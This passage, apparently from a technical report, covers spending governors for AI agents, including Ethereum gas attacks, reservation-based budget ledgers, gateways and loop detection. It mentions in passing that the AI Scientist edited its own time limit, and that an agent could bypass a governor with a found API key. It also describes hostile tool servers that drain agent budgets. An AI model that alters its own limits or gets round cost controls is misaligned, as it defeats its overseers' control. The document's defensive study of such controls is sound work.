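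All meters descended from one original meter, and the time a program used counted against its own meter and every meter above it. If a department with 60 minutes gave two projects 40 minutes each, the department's meter would stop both after 60 minutes of combined use. An owner could give projects generous allowances, since most would not use all of their time, and still have a firm limit on the total.

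Space banks limited storage the way meters limited processor time. A department that had bought a megabyte got a bank of 256 four-kilobyte pages and could divide the bank into smaller ones. A program that requested storage from an empty bank received an error and kept running. Unlike processor time, storage could be returned to the bank for someone else to use.

Neither paper reports that anyone got around the meters, but in 1986 the meters counted only processor time. Each program had its own meter, so when a customer's program called a shared service, the work counted against the service's meter. A customer who sent enough requests could probably have used up the service's processor time, much as an attacker drains the budget of a company that pays for its own model calls.

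### Telescript's permits

The closest predecessor of an agent budget is the permit in Telescript, a system General Magic developed in the 1990s. Telescript agents were ordinary programs, with no language model, that could pause, move across a network to another computer and continue there, for example to buy theatre tickets for their owner. In *Mobile Agent White Paper*, White (1996) argued that they needed limits because they would usually run unattended on other people's machines, where the agents' owners would not see them misbehave.

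A permit could limit an agent's lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes and the amount of computation it could use. It also listed the kinds of instruction the agent could carry out, such as creating other agents. The system blocked a forbidden instruction, but it destroyed an agent that tried to exceed one of the numerical limits. The agent could read its permit but not extend it. The agent's owner, the place it was visiting and the operator of that part of the network could each set a permit, and the agent could do only what all three allowed.

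An agent that created others had to share its allowance with them. Under this rule, the family of 364 agents described earlier would have $2 to spend in total instead of $2 each.

In White's main example, an agent travels to an online warehouse and waits there for a product to become cheaper. The warehouse cuts its prices by 5% on the first of each month, so a customer who wants at least 20% off has to wait for five cuts. Waiting uses almost no computation, so a limit on computation alone would let the agent wait for years, but its lifetime limit ends the wait.

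Before it leaves home, the shopping agent limits itself to 90% of its permitted lifetime and computation. If it exceeds either limit, the system notifies it, and it uses the remaining 10% to travel home and report. Without that reserve, an agent that used too much would be destroyed, along with everything it had found out. But someone has to choose the 10% in advance, and an agent that has travelled a long way over a slow network may need more.

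Telescript never came into wide use, so attackers had little reason to test its permits. White wrote that the electronic marketplace General Magic had designed them for did not exist yet.

### How Ethereum charges for computation

Attackers have tested Ethereum's meter much harder. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a network of computers that keep identical records. Anyone can submit a program, called a smart contract, and every computer that checks the records has to run it. A contract with an endless loop would stall the whole network, so Ethereum charges for each instruction in a unit called gas.

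Paying for a transaction works like this:

1. The sender chooses the most gas the transaction may use and offers a price per unit in ether, Ethereum's currency.
2. The network takes payment for the full amount in advance. For 100,000 units at ten billionths of an ether each, that is 0.001 ether.
3. Each instruction uses up a set amount of gas. Adding two numbers takes 3 units, while reading a stored value for the first time takes 2,100.
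4. If the transaction finishes after 60,000 units, the sender gets 0.0004 ether back.
5. If it needs more than 100,000 units, it stops when the gas runs out. The network reverses every change the transaction made but keeps the full payment, because its computers have already done the work.

The reversal means money can't leave one account without arriving in another. It works because all the effects are entries in records the network controls. An AI agent's host can't take back an email or a purchase in the same way.

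Every computer on the network counts gas itself, so a contract can't tamper with the meter. Because the counts must agree, all the computers must use the same table of gas costs. Changing one entry requires a hard fork, an upgrade in which the whole network switches to new rules at the same moment.

The network adds transactions to its records in batches called blocks. Each block has its own gas limit, which is meant to ensure that any computer on the network can check the block in time. This works only if the gas charged for each instruction reflects how long the instruction takes to run.

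### The 2016 attacks

On 22 September 2016, an attacker filled Ethereum blocks with an instruction called EXTCODESIZE, which looks up the size of another contract. The attacker paid for all the gas, but the instruction used little of it, even though computers checking the blocks often had to fetch the contract from disk. Buterin (2016) reported in *Transaction spam attack* that about 50,000 disk fetches made some blocks take 20 to 60 seconds to check. The network slowed to between a half and a third of its normal rate of block production but never stopped completely.

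Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, recommended that users keep more data in memory to avoid some of the disk reads, and that miners, who assembled the blocks, cut the gas limit to about a third. The lower limit reduced the damage an attacker could do with each block but left less room for everyone else's transactions.

The attacks continued for weeks. *Broken Metre*, a talk transcript from diyhpl.us, describes one that used SUICIDE, an instruction for removing contracts, to create empty accounts for very little gas. Every computer on the network then had to store them. By 13 October, users were having trouble getting transactions into blocks. Swende (2016), in *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes*, asked miners to temporarily lower the block limit to 500,000 gas, a third of the figure Buterin had recommended three weeks earlier.

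Software patches helped, but Swende wrote that the attacks had shown the gas costs needed to change. A hard fork later in October raised them. Buterin's *Long-term gas cost changes for IO-heavy operations to mitigate transaction spam attacks* specifies the increase for EXTCODESIZE, from 20 to 700. The security company ChainSecurity lists two others, from 40 to 700 for calling another contract and from 50 to 200 for reading a stored value. Higher gas costs could not remove the empty accounts the attackers had already created, so Swende also announced another fork to clear them.

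Before the change, a million gas paid for 50,000 uses of EXTCODESIZE. Afterwards it paid for about 1,430.

### Why a meter is only as good as its prices

Suppose an instruction costs p units of gas and really takes c seconds. A budget of G units then buys this much computing time:

G × c/p

An attacker will choose the instruction with the highest ratio of c to p, so the worst case for a block depends on the most underpriced instruction, even if prices are about right on average. Programs that aren't attacks use a mixture of instructions, so they may never reveal the problem.

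A correct price can also go out of date. As Ethereum's records grow, finding an account takes more disk reads. *Broken Metre*, a 2019 paper on these attacks, led three researchers to submit a working attack to Ethereum's bug bounty that October. Swende and Szilagyi (2021) disclosed the results in *Dodging a bullet*. A transaction with 10 million gas kept Geth, a widely used Ethereum program, busy for about 70 seconds when it used an instruction that cost 400 gas per lookup, and for about 38 seconds when it used a similar one that cost 700. The time per lookup was nearly the same in both cases, roughly 2.7 milliseconds if the attack's other instructions cost nothing, so the higher price shortened the delay only by reducing the number of lookups.

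*Empirically Analyzing Ethereum's Gas Mechanism* (2019) compared gas with the time real transactions took and found that gas was a poor measure of the resources used by disk access.

The developers first considered a penalty for looking up an account that didn't exist. But a computer had to do the lookup to find out whether the penalty applied. If the transaction had too little gas left to cover the penalty, the lookup failed after the computer had already done the work. One contract can call another and give it only part of its gas, so an attacker could let the inner contract fail, keep most of the gas and repeat the attack. The developers dropped the idea because of this problem, which Swende and Szilagyi call unpaid consumption. The same problem arises whenever a system does the work before checking that the user has enough budget for it.

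An upgrade in April 2021 instead raised the cost of the first access to an account or stored value in a transaction and kept later accesses cheap. Ordinary users paid less than 1% more overall. In a benchmark with 25 million gas, the attack's running time fell from 14.3 seconds to about 3.1. Geth had also started to keep a second copy of the records that was faster to search and took up 25 gigabytes of disk space. With this copy, the time fell to about 0.3 seconds. The software change therefore cut the running time about tenfold, compared with fivefold for the new prices. At 2021 prices, an attacker could have bought a full block for about 1.5 ether.

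Ethereum's developers are changing gas charges again in an upgrade called Glamsterdam. Silva and Dietrichs (2025), in *EIP-8007*, acknowledge that the current model often prices operations incorrectly. Their draft raises the charge for creating an account from 25,000 to 183,600 gas, and for filling a new storage slot from 20,000 to 97,920. It also meters new storage separately from computing, which makes sense because a stored record remains a burden for years after a calculation finishes. Earlier drafts also raised the charges for some computing instructions, but the developers dropped those increases when new software ran the instructions fast enough.

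Correcting a price can break legitimate programs that relied on the old one. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) describes a test that replayed past transactions at the new costs. Most were unaffected, and most of the affected contracts would work again with a higher gas limit. A few failed even then, typically because they contained fixed gas amounts. Chowdhary's *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (2026) reports that a security review of the storage charges delayed a trial on a test network from October to 15 December. The main network has no date yet.

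A service that the governor's meter leaves out is the agent equivalent of an underpriced instruction. For example, a limit on model tokens does not count the cost of renting a server.

### Limits on rates, failures and silence

Other limits in online services depend on how quickly requests arrive, how often calls fail or how long a program has been silent, rather than on a fixed total.

| Mechanism | What it meters | Who holds the meter | What happens at the limit | What it misses |
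|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token bucket | Requests over time | The service receiving them | The service refuses or delays requests | Slow overuse, and differences in cost between requests |
| Circuit breaker | Recent failures of another service | The program making the calls | The program stops calling for a while, then tries again | Calls that succeed but achieve nothing |
| Retry budget | Retries as a share of requests | The program making the calls | The program reports the error instead of retrying | Repeated work that looks like a new request |
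| Watchdog timer | Time since the last "alive" signal | A separate circuit | The circuit resets the machine | A stuck program that still sends the signal |

The tokens in a token bucket are credits and have nothing to do with the text that models process. The bucket holds at most b credits and refills at r credits a second. Each request uses one, so the number of requests in any period of t seconds can't exceed:

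b + r·t

If a customer's bucket holds 100 credits and refills at ten a second, the customer can send 100 requests at once but no more than 36,100 in an hour. This allows short bursts of legitimate work while protecting the service from a sustained flood. It doesn't limit total use over time, because the bucket keeps refilling. The planner loop in LiteRAG, which makes one attempt every five seconds, would never empty this bucket but would cost $346 a day. A service can deduct more credits for expensive requests, but then it has to set the right number of credits for each kind of request, as Ethereum does.

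A circuit breaker, named after the electrical switch, protects a program from a service that has stopped working. After five failures in a row, for example, it might block all calls to the service for a minute and then let one through as a test. If the test succeeds, normal calls resume, and if it fails, the breaker waits another minute. With these settings, the accounting agent whose formatting tool kept failing could have called that tool only about 65 times in an hour. It could still have paid for model calls while looking for another way to correct the record.

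Retry budgets prevent a small failure from growing. If a service receives 1,000 requests a second and every customer's program tries each request up to three times, a complete failure raises the load to 3,000 while the service is trying to recover. If a retry budget limits the added load to 10%, it rises only to 1,100. The difference grows when services call one another in a chain. With three layers, three attempts at each can multiply the load on the last service by 27, while 10% budgets raise it by only a third. An agent can easily escape this kind of limit, because if the model rewords a failed search and sends it again, the software treats it as a new request.

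A hardware watchdog timer handles a different fault, in which a program stops responding. The timer is a separate circuit that counts down from, say, ten seconds. A healthy program keeps setting it back to its starting value. If the program freezes, the count reaches zero and the circuit resets the machine, which makes watchdogs valuable in equipment that is hard to reach. However, if the fault returns after each reset, the machine may keep restarting.

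A watchdog misses a stuck program that still sends the "alive" signal. This can happen when a programmer puts the signal in a routine that runs automatically every second, because the routine keeps resetting the timer even if the main program is waiting forever for a sensor. In a better design, each important task records that it has completed some work, and the program sends the signal only if all of these tasks have done so since the last signal. Some timers also reject signals that arrive too soon, which catches a program stuck in a fast loop that keeps sending the signal.

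An agent stuck in a loop can pass a simple watchdog's check because it keeps making calls and producing text. A useful check has to test for verified progress, meaning a step towards the goal that the host has confirmed from outside evidence rather than the agent's own report.

### Why a monitor can enforce a limit without predicting the program

No general method can tell in advance, for every program, whether it will run forever. The proof goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program would eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker is wrong in either case, so it can't exist.

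The proof rules out a checker that works on all programs, but many programs are easy to judge, such as a loop that counts to ten. Tools like IAL-Scan are useful because they look for missing limits, even though they will make some mistakes.

A spending limit needs no prediction. Let S be the amount spent so far, c the most that the next step could cost and B the budget. Before each step, a monitor checks whether:

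S + c ≤ B

The governor allows a step only if the step's cost would not take total spending, S, above the budget, B. Since S starts at zero, it never exceeds B, whatever the program does. The limit also guarantees that the run ends, provided that every step has a minimum cost. With a budget of $10 and at least one cent per step, a run can't have more than 1,000 steps.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching each step of a program and stopping the program if it is about to break a rule. The monitor observes what has happened so far but not what will happen later. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens, such as "never spend more than B". A program that breaks a rule of this kind does so at a definite point, and nothing it does later can undo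 the violation.

A monitor can't enforce the rule that an agent must finish its task. However long the agent has been running, it might still finish on the next step, so the monitor can never determine that it has broken the rule. Stopping the agent would only guarantee that it doesn't finish. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, a governor can prevent an agent from spending its budget on anything outside the task, but it can't make the agent succeed.

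A stricter rule also enforces any looser one. A budget of $5 keeps spending below $10, and a budget of zero satisfies every spending limit by preventing all work. The theory therefore provides no basis for choosing a value of B. The right value depends on how much useful work the limit would interrupt.

Schneider also shows that monitors can be combined. If one limits tokens, another limits the number of sub-agents and a third blocks purchases, a program running under all three has to obey all three rules. Each monitor can be simple and sit in the part of the system it controls.

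The guarantee holds only if the monitor checks every step that costs money and has a reliable upper limit on the cost of each one. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor, because a program that can change the monitor's records can defeat it. The AI Scientist's time limit did not meet this last condition.

Finally, the monitor has to be able to stop whatever it is limiting. Schneider considers a rule that nobody should wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule by stopping the program, because time continues to pass. It could if the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds. Some of an agent's costs, such as the hourly charge for a rented server it started, also keep growing after the agent stops.

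Basin, Jugé and colleagues extended Schneider's theory to such cases in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. A host can block an agent's request for a new server, but if it cannot shut the server down later, it can only observe the hourly charges. To keep the total below B, it would have to count all those future charges before letting the server start.

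## Checking the budget before each call

Suppose an agent has spent $9.50 of a $10 budget when it starts ten model calls at once. Before each call, the host checks whether the run has spent $10 yet. It hasn't, so all ten calls go ahead. Each costs $1, and the run ends at $19.50. The host checked only the money already spent and ignored the cost of the calls it was about to allow.

### How late checks leak

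If the budget check acts only after the limit is crossed, an agent that makes one call at a time can overspend by at most one call. LiteLLM is a gateway, a server that passes an agent's calls to model providers and can meter or refuse them. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* gives an example in which a session with a $5 limit stops at $5.0032. Zhang and colleagues tested a cost breaker that also acts only after spending has crossed its threshold. In offline tests on sequences of calls designed to avoid their other controls, spending reached $0.105 against a limit of $0.10. When they switched off the control that detects sudden context growth, one sequence reached $0.127.

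These amounts are small because the calls were cheap. The archive run's sixtieth call costs $2.38 without caching. Under a $70 limit, the host would allow that call with $69.38 already spent, and the run would end at $71.76.

Parallel threads can each add to the excess. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar cap shared by all the threads of a hosted agent's session. The platform checks the total before each model request but lets requests already under way finish, so a session with a 50-cent cap can end at 53 cents. The excess can be as much as the cost of one request per thread, which could be about $48 if 20 threads each send a request as large as the archive run's sixtieth. Docker's agent software checks between turns, according to Docker's *Budget*, so it can exceed its limit by the cost of the turn under way.

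Anthropic and Docker both advise customers to leave a margin, which is reasonable for an agent with one or two threads but doesn't work for the ten parallel calls. Those calls can add $10 to whatever the run has already spent, so the owner would have to set the threshold close to zero to guarantee a total of $10. The run would then stop after its first batch.

### Reserve, call and settle

The remedy is to count a call's cost before making it. A reservation is budget that the host sets aside for a call, equal to the most the call could cost. Settlement replaces the reservation with the actual cost once the call has finished. Suppose the archive agent has spent $7.14 of a $10 hard cap and is about to make its 20th call, without caching:

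1. The host assembles the complete request and counts its tokens. There are 97,000, which cost 78 cents.
2. The host adds the price of the longest reply it will allow. At 4,000 tokens, that is 16 cents, so the call can't cost more than 94 cents.
3. The host checks that 94 cents fits within the remaining $2.86 and reserves it.
4. The host sends the request.
5. The model replies with 100 tokens. The host records the actual cost of 78 cents and releases the other 16 cents for later calls.

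In the monitor's check S + c ≤ B, S now covers only settled spending, and the host adds R, the total of all open reservations. It allows the call only if:

S + R + c ≤ B

Reserving money for each call before it starts prevents parallel calls from overspending the budget. Suppose an agent has spent $9.50 of a $10 budget and tries to start ten calls at once, each requiring a $1 reservation. The governor refuses all ten because only 50 cents is left. If $2.50 were left, two calls could start.

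The check and the reservation have to happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise ten calls can all pass the check before any has reserved its budget. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, therefore distinguishes a quick preliminary check, which reserves no budget, from a reservation recorded before the work starts.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested a parent agent that gave work to several sub-agents at once. A Python program with no lock on the shared budget overspent in all 30 runs. Three versions that stopped sub-agents from spending the same part of the budget twice never overspent. One was Khan's software, written in Rust, whose compiler rejects a program that copies a budget or uses it again after giving it away. A Python counter with a proper lock also never overspent, so the advantage of the Rust version is that a programmer can't forget to include the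 protection.

Khan also compared this software with five existing kinds of limit, using an agent that kept retrying. With a two-cent cap, all five overspent in all 30 runs, while Khan's software never did. A four-line Python counter that made the same estimate before each call also stayed within the cap. Limits on the number of steps did worst. In a separate test with a cap of about half a cent, one step limit let spending reach almost 14 times the cap.

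### The cost of reserving too much

A reservation has to cover the worst case, so most reservations are too large. Khan's default method estimates tokens from the length of the text and adds a safety margin. Across 5,190 calls, it reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5 times. Counting tokens exactly brought the ratio close to one but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

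Prompt caching widens the range of what a call might cost. If the archive agent's 20th call finds its history in the cache, it costs about 7 cents. If not, the provider may charge a higher price to cache the whole prompt again, and with a 4,000-token reply the call could cost $1.13. A governor that reserves only the discounted price can exceed its cap after a single cache miss, but if it reserves the full price, it may refuse work that would easily have fit within the budget.

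*When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) reports a probable false interruption. Its software refused to start a task because the first call needed a reservation of 4 cents and the task's allowance was 2.5 cents. The 215 calls with a confirmed cost in the main experiment averaged less than a tenth of a cent each, so the refused call would probably have fitted within the allowance.

Waiting avoids some of these refusals, because other calls under way may soon settle and release enough budget for the next one. The host can also lower the limit on the reply's length. If $1 is left and the input costs 90 cents, the other 10 cents pays for 2,500 output tokens at Fable 5.2's price. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for building agents, reduces each reply's limit to the number of tokens left in the budget. This keeps a run going when the next step is short, but if the task needs a long answer,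 the owner may pay for an incomplete one.

### A ledger that always adds up

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) build a complete defence around reservations. Their host divides a task into steps and gives each step an account of tokens. It also keeps a separate pool for recovering interrupted work. At every moment, the ledger has to satisfy:

H = S + P + A_step + A_free + A_recovery

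H is the cap on the whole run, S is settled consumption, and P is the total reserved for calls that are under way or whose token use is still unknown. The other three terms are unspent tokens: those in the accounts of individual steps, those the host hasn't yet assigned, and those in the recovery pool. The table shows how one call changes a ledger with a cap of one million tokens.

| Event | Settled | Reserved | Step accounts | Unassigned | Recovery pool |
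|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| The host funds the first step | 0 | 0 | 200,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| The host reserves tokens for a call | 0 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| The call uses 30,000 tokens | 30,000 | 0 | 170,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| The host confirms that the step is complete | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 870,000 | 100,000 |

Every row adds up to one million. Tokens move between columns, but retries, restarts and agent name changes don't create new ones. Since no column can fall below zero, settled consumption can't exceed H.

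The host records each reservation permanently before it sends the request. If the connection then fails, the provider may or may not have done the work, so the host keeps the reservation open and doesn't automatically resend the request. After settlement, the host checks the result before passing it to the agent, so a call can use tokens and produce a result that the agent never sees.

### What the bound assumes

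The ledger guarantees only that the records are consistent. For the real bill to stay below the cap, several other things have to be true:

- The host's count of input tokens is exact or too high. The count has to include the standing instructions, tool descriptions and history, and match the way the provider counts them.
- The provider stops the reply at the maximum length, and that maximum covers hidden reasoning. Khan excludes reasoning models from the guarantee because providers can bill reasoning tokens beyond the output limit. An owner needs to check how the limit works for each model.
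- The provider doesn't report less usage than it bills. Khan cites several bug reports about missing usage data, and a reply that the host cancels midway may never produce a final count.
- If the cap is in dollars, prices stay the same throughout the run.
- Every call passes through the governor, and nobody has tampered with its records.

If a call costs more than its reservation, Chen and colleagues' system stops the run and no longer treats the bound as guaranteed. Stopping limits further damage but can't recover the excess. The assumption about usage reports matters only when the host releases unused budget. A very cautious host could treat every reservation as fully spent and do without the reports, but it would run out of budget much sooner.

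A less extreme rule is to keep the full reservation only for calls whose cost the host can't confirm. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* did this for six of its 221 calls. The confirmed calls cost 12 cents in total, and including the reservations for the other six raised the upper bound to 36 cents. Fewer than 3% of the calls accounted for two-thirds of the upper bound. An attacker who could make calls fail after the host had sent them might use up the budget with reservations while the actual bill stayed much smaller.

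Errors in the governor can also break the bound. An early version of Concordat accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent a negative allowance increased the parent's budget. It also let runs continue after their dollar budget had run out. Its developers fixed both errors in the next version.

### Bounded Autonomy under attack

Chen and colleagues tested their system on 127 tasks from a benchmark that simulates customer service for airlines, shops, banks and phone companies. The comparison agent followed the same task plans without the budgets and other controls. With no attack, both completed 76% of the tasks using the model Qwen3.8-Flash and used about 180,000 tokens per task. The table shows the results for the highest intensity of each attack.

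| Attack | Tokens per task without the controls | Tokens per task with the controls | Reduction | Task success with the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool returns | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 percentage points lower |
| Persistent padding | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 43%, down from 57% |
| Induced errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 48%, up from 43% |

The percentages partly reflect how many tokens each attack added. The controls removed about 96% of the tokens that oversized returns added beyond normal use, 65% of those from padding and 30% of those from induced errors. The error attack was also mild, with at most four false errors per task, so it doesn't show how the system would handle thousands of retries like the accounting agent's.

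With persistent padding, the budget saved tokens, but the agent finished fewer tasks. A budget limits the total, but padding can still use up tokens that the task needs. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. At the highest attack intensity, token use fell by about 74% for oversized returns, 14% for padding and 8% for errors, and fewer tasks succeeded under padding and errors.

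These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the reservations contributed. The host also limited the size of tool returns and replaced the history of each completed step with a short summary of facts. Those two controls probably explain much of the saving on oversized returns.

The system also needs to know the task's structure in advance. Before a run starts, the host loads a fixed plan that lists each step, the tools it may use and a test of whether it is complete. The agent can choose how to carry out a step but can't add new ones. To test whether a customer's refund is complete, the host can check the company's order records. Such a test would be much harder to write for "find out why sales fell", where the agent discovers the steps as it works. Setting each step's budget and recovering interrupted steps both depend on this plan. Reservations don't depend on it,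 so a host can use them for any task if it can calculate the most that each call could take from the budget.

### Where the governor has to sit

A governor is useless if the agent can bypass it or change its settings, as the AI Scientist did when it edited its own time limit. An agent that can run commands might also find the model provider's API key on its machine and call the provider directly. Chen and colleagues' design therefore keeps the credentials in a gateway outside the agent. The gateway makes every model and tool call on the agent's behalf, so an agent that tries to bypass it has no valid key.

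This protects against the agent but not against someone who steals the key from the gateway. A thief can call the provider from any computer, bypassing the governor, so the provider's own spending cap is still worth setting.

The tool servers are a poor place for this control, because an attacker may operate them and they don't have the total cost of the run. Few of them limit anything anyway. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for MCP servers and related software, and found a relevant safeguard in 17, only one of which limited cost. When they reported the risk to the maintainers of MCP's Python software kit, the maintainers replied that the host application is responsible for controlling how tool results return to the model.

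The governor's records also have to survive a failure. LiteLLM keeps a running total of spending in a fast temporary store and the permanent record in a database. *Budgets, Rate Limits* warns that if the temporary store restarts from an old copy, the total may be too low, which could let a customer spend past the limit. An optional setting makes LiteLLM check the database as well and refuse requests when it can't confirm the total from either source. The setting is safer for a hard cap, but a database fault can then stop every agent. Without a database, LiteLLM skips the overall budget check and keeps serving requests.

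### Accounting by run

A gateway usually adds up spending by API key, user or team. Microsoft argues that these are the wrong units for agents, because a single run can use several keys, providers and programs, while many runs can share one key. If 100 runs share a key with a $500 budget, one runaway run can use all of it and stop the other 99. If one run uses five keys, each with a $100 budget, it can spend $500 without exceeding any limit.

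Microsoft's TokenOps system attaches an identifier to each run and passes it along when the work moves to another program. In the first version, a run with a $2 cap could still spend $4 while every check passed, because a research agent and a summarizing agent ran as separate programs and each kept its own count of spending, starting at zero. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count to a ledger that both programs share.

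The fix is incomplete in the default settings. To avoid delay, each program reads a local copy of the count and updates the shared ledger just after each call. Several programs that start calls at the same time can all rely on the same outdated total, as in the ten-call example. A strict mode reads the shared ledger before every call. This adds a trip across the network, but the delay is probably minor for a model call that takes several seconds. Even in strict mode, the read and the reservation have to happen in a single step.

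Microsoft's comparison places LiteLLM among the tools that work at the level of a request, project or user. According to its documentation, LiteLLM can also limit a session if every call in it carries the same trace ID. The program making the calls supplies this ID, so a faulty or hostile program could start a new budget by changing it. The host should create the ID and attach it where the agent can't alter it. The session counters also expire after an hour by default, which is too short for many agents.

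LiteLLM now uses reservations by default for its ordinary budgets, but its description of the session limit mentions only costs already recorded. The table compares these controls.

| Control | What it adds up | What it checks before a call | How far spending can exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, ordinary budget | A key, user or team | Recorded costs plus reservations | Not at all, if the estimates are high enough |
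| LiteLLM, session budget | Calls with one trace ID | Recorded costs | By the calls under way |
| Anthropic | All threads of a session | Recorded costs | By one request per thread |
| Docker | All agents in a session | Recorded costs, between turns | By the turn under way |
| TokenOps, default settings | A run | A local copy of the total, plus the next call's worst case | By calls not yet in that copy |
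| Bounded Autonomy | A run | Settled tokens plus reservations | Not at all, if its assumptions hold |

In a test of 27 trials, TokenOps reduced the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents compared with no controls. The share of runs that finished within the cap rose from 67% to 96%. That second comparison favours TokenOps, because an uncontrolled run that finished the task but went over the cap counted as a failure. The test also didn't check whether the answers were correct. Some of the saving probably came from features other than the budget check, such as switching to a cheaper model when a run had used about 80% of its budget.

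### What a token meter misses

Chen and colleagues' ledger counts only tokens, so a tool that uses no model adds nothing to it. They limit such tools separately, by number of calls, running time and result size. These limits prevent an endless series of tool calls, but they don't measure what the calls cost. In their tests, a run could make up to 400 tool calls, which would cost $4 at one cent per call and $1,200 at $3 per call.

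A dollar budget can include these charges if the governor knows the price. Anthropic's session budget adds the cost of web searches and running time to the cost of tokens. LiteLLM can't reserve money for some image and audio services because they have no price per token. It also can't calculate the cost of a batch job, a file of requests to be processed together, because the customer's submission identifies the file without including its contents. In both cases it has to rely on costs recorded afterwards.

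Products also differ in how they treat a model with no known price. Docker counts its cost as zero and displays a warning, while Anthropic refuses to start a session that has a budget if any agent in the session uses such a model. Anthropic's rule is safer for a hard cap, but Docker's is more convenient for someone running a model on their own computer, where the extra cost may be close to zero.

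For a rented machine, the reservation must also cover charges that continue after the agent stops. Suppose a server costs $2 an hour, and a separate program will shut it down after 12 hours whatever the agent does. The governor reserves $24 before the server starts. If the host confirms that the server stopped after three hours, the governor records a cost of $6 and releases the other $18. Without a forced shutdown, no reservation is guaranteed to be large enough, because the hourly charges could continue indefinitely.

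Some charges also depend on what happens while the server is running. Outgoing traffic can cost more than the machine, so the host has to limit the traffic or reserve enough to cover the most the server could send. The host can't settle that part of the bill until AWS's cost data arrives, which takes about a day, so it has to keep the run's reservation open even if the run has ended.

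## Detecting loops and trimming what is carried forward

Reservations keep a run within its cap, but a run that has gone wrong can still spend the full amount. Suppose the archive agent has a $10 cap and gets stuck on page 3, requesting it again after every reply. Without caching, it makes 22 calls and spends $9.59 on input before the governor refuses the next one. If the governor stopped the run at the third identical request, the run would end after five calls and 48 cents.

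A lower cap would also reduce the loss, but it must still allow the longest legitimate run, and Bai and colleagues found that runs on the same task can differ in cost by a factor of 30. A governor therefore needs warning signs that appear well before a run reaches the cap. Each of these signs also appears in some legitimate runs, so acting on them can interrupt legitimate work.

### Repeated calls

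The easiest sign of a loop to check for is an agent repeatedly calling the same tool with the same inputs. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a host that computes a short fingerprint of each call's tool name and inputs and compares it with those of the last 20 calls. This catches a stuck agent within three repetitions. The developers added the check after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. Their earlier limits counted all calls to the same kind of tool, so reading one file ten times counted the same as reading ten files.

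Polling is the legitimate behaviour that looks most like a loop. An agent waiting for a long job to finish may check its status every minute with the same call. Comparing the results as well as the calls helps, because a change in status from 40% to 60% is new information. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a loop only if both the call and its result match an earlier step. But polling a job that returns "waiting" ten times in a row still meets that definition.

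A single repeat is weak evidence that a run will fail. In tests of six models, Chen, Singh and colleagues found that 59.5% of runs containing a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. A governor that stopped every run at its first repeat would therefore have stopped many that later succeeded.

Working systems wait for more repeats, but the number varies. The table compares the default settings in OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection*, OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* and OpenHands' *agent stuck detector*. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models, and OpenHands is an open-source coding agent.

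| System | What counts as a repeat | When it acts | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Same inputs | Records the 2nd, refuses the 3rd, ends the run at the 6th | No |
| OpenClaw | Same inputs for a warning, same results too for a block | Warns at 10, blocks at 20 | No |
| OpenHands | Same action and same result | Flags the run as stuck at 4 | Yes |

A threshold of 20 would save nothing in the archive example, where the 22nd call is the 20th request for page 3. OpenRouter acts much sooner but ignores results, so a developer has to exempt polling tools by hand. If a model sends five identical calls at once, OpenRouter counts them as one, because the model hasn't yet received a result that should have led it to make a different call.

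All these checks miss a loop if a small detail, such as a timestamp, changes each time. OpenRouter lets developers choose which inputs matter for each tool, so searches for "Cats" and "cats" can count as the same call. A hostile server can still evade this by requiring a new page number or code at every step. An agent doing legitimate work, such as paging through a long archive, also sends new numbers and gets new text back, so checking for repeats can't separate that work from an attack.

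Refusing the repeated call doesn't always break the loop. Chen, Singh and colleagues tried a blocker that returned the earlier result instead of running the call again. In 71.3% of tasks, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. The owner pays for a model call each time the model proposes a repeat, which is why OpenRouter warns developers not to refuse calls without also setting a point at which the run ends.

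A message telling the model that it is repeating itself may work better. In *RADAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for processing DNA-sequencing data, such a message stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases. The other two loops continued until they reached a cap on calls.

### Repeated errors

An agent that keeps getting the same error is probably stuck, even if it changes its inputs. OpenHands treats an agent as stuck after three repetitions of an action that ends in an error, compared with four for other repeats. A similar rule would probably have stopped the accounting agent within seconds, provided its formatting tool returned the same message each time.

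Retrying a slow or overloaded service looks like a loop, but the fourth attempt may well succeed. The type of error helps distinguish the two, since a timeout may pass but a corrupted record will not repair itself. Chen, Lyu and colleagues therefore treat repeated errors that retrying cannot fix as a sign of a loop. They allow a retry after a temporary failure only once the host has established what the first attempt did. An attacker can fake timeouts, so a host also has to limit retries that look reasonable.

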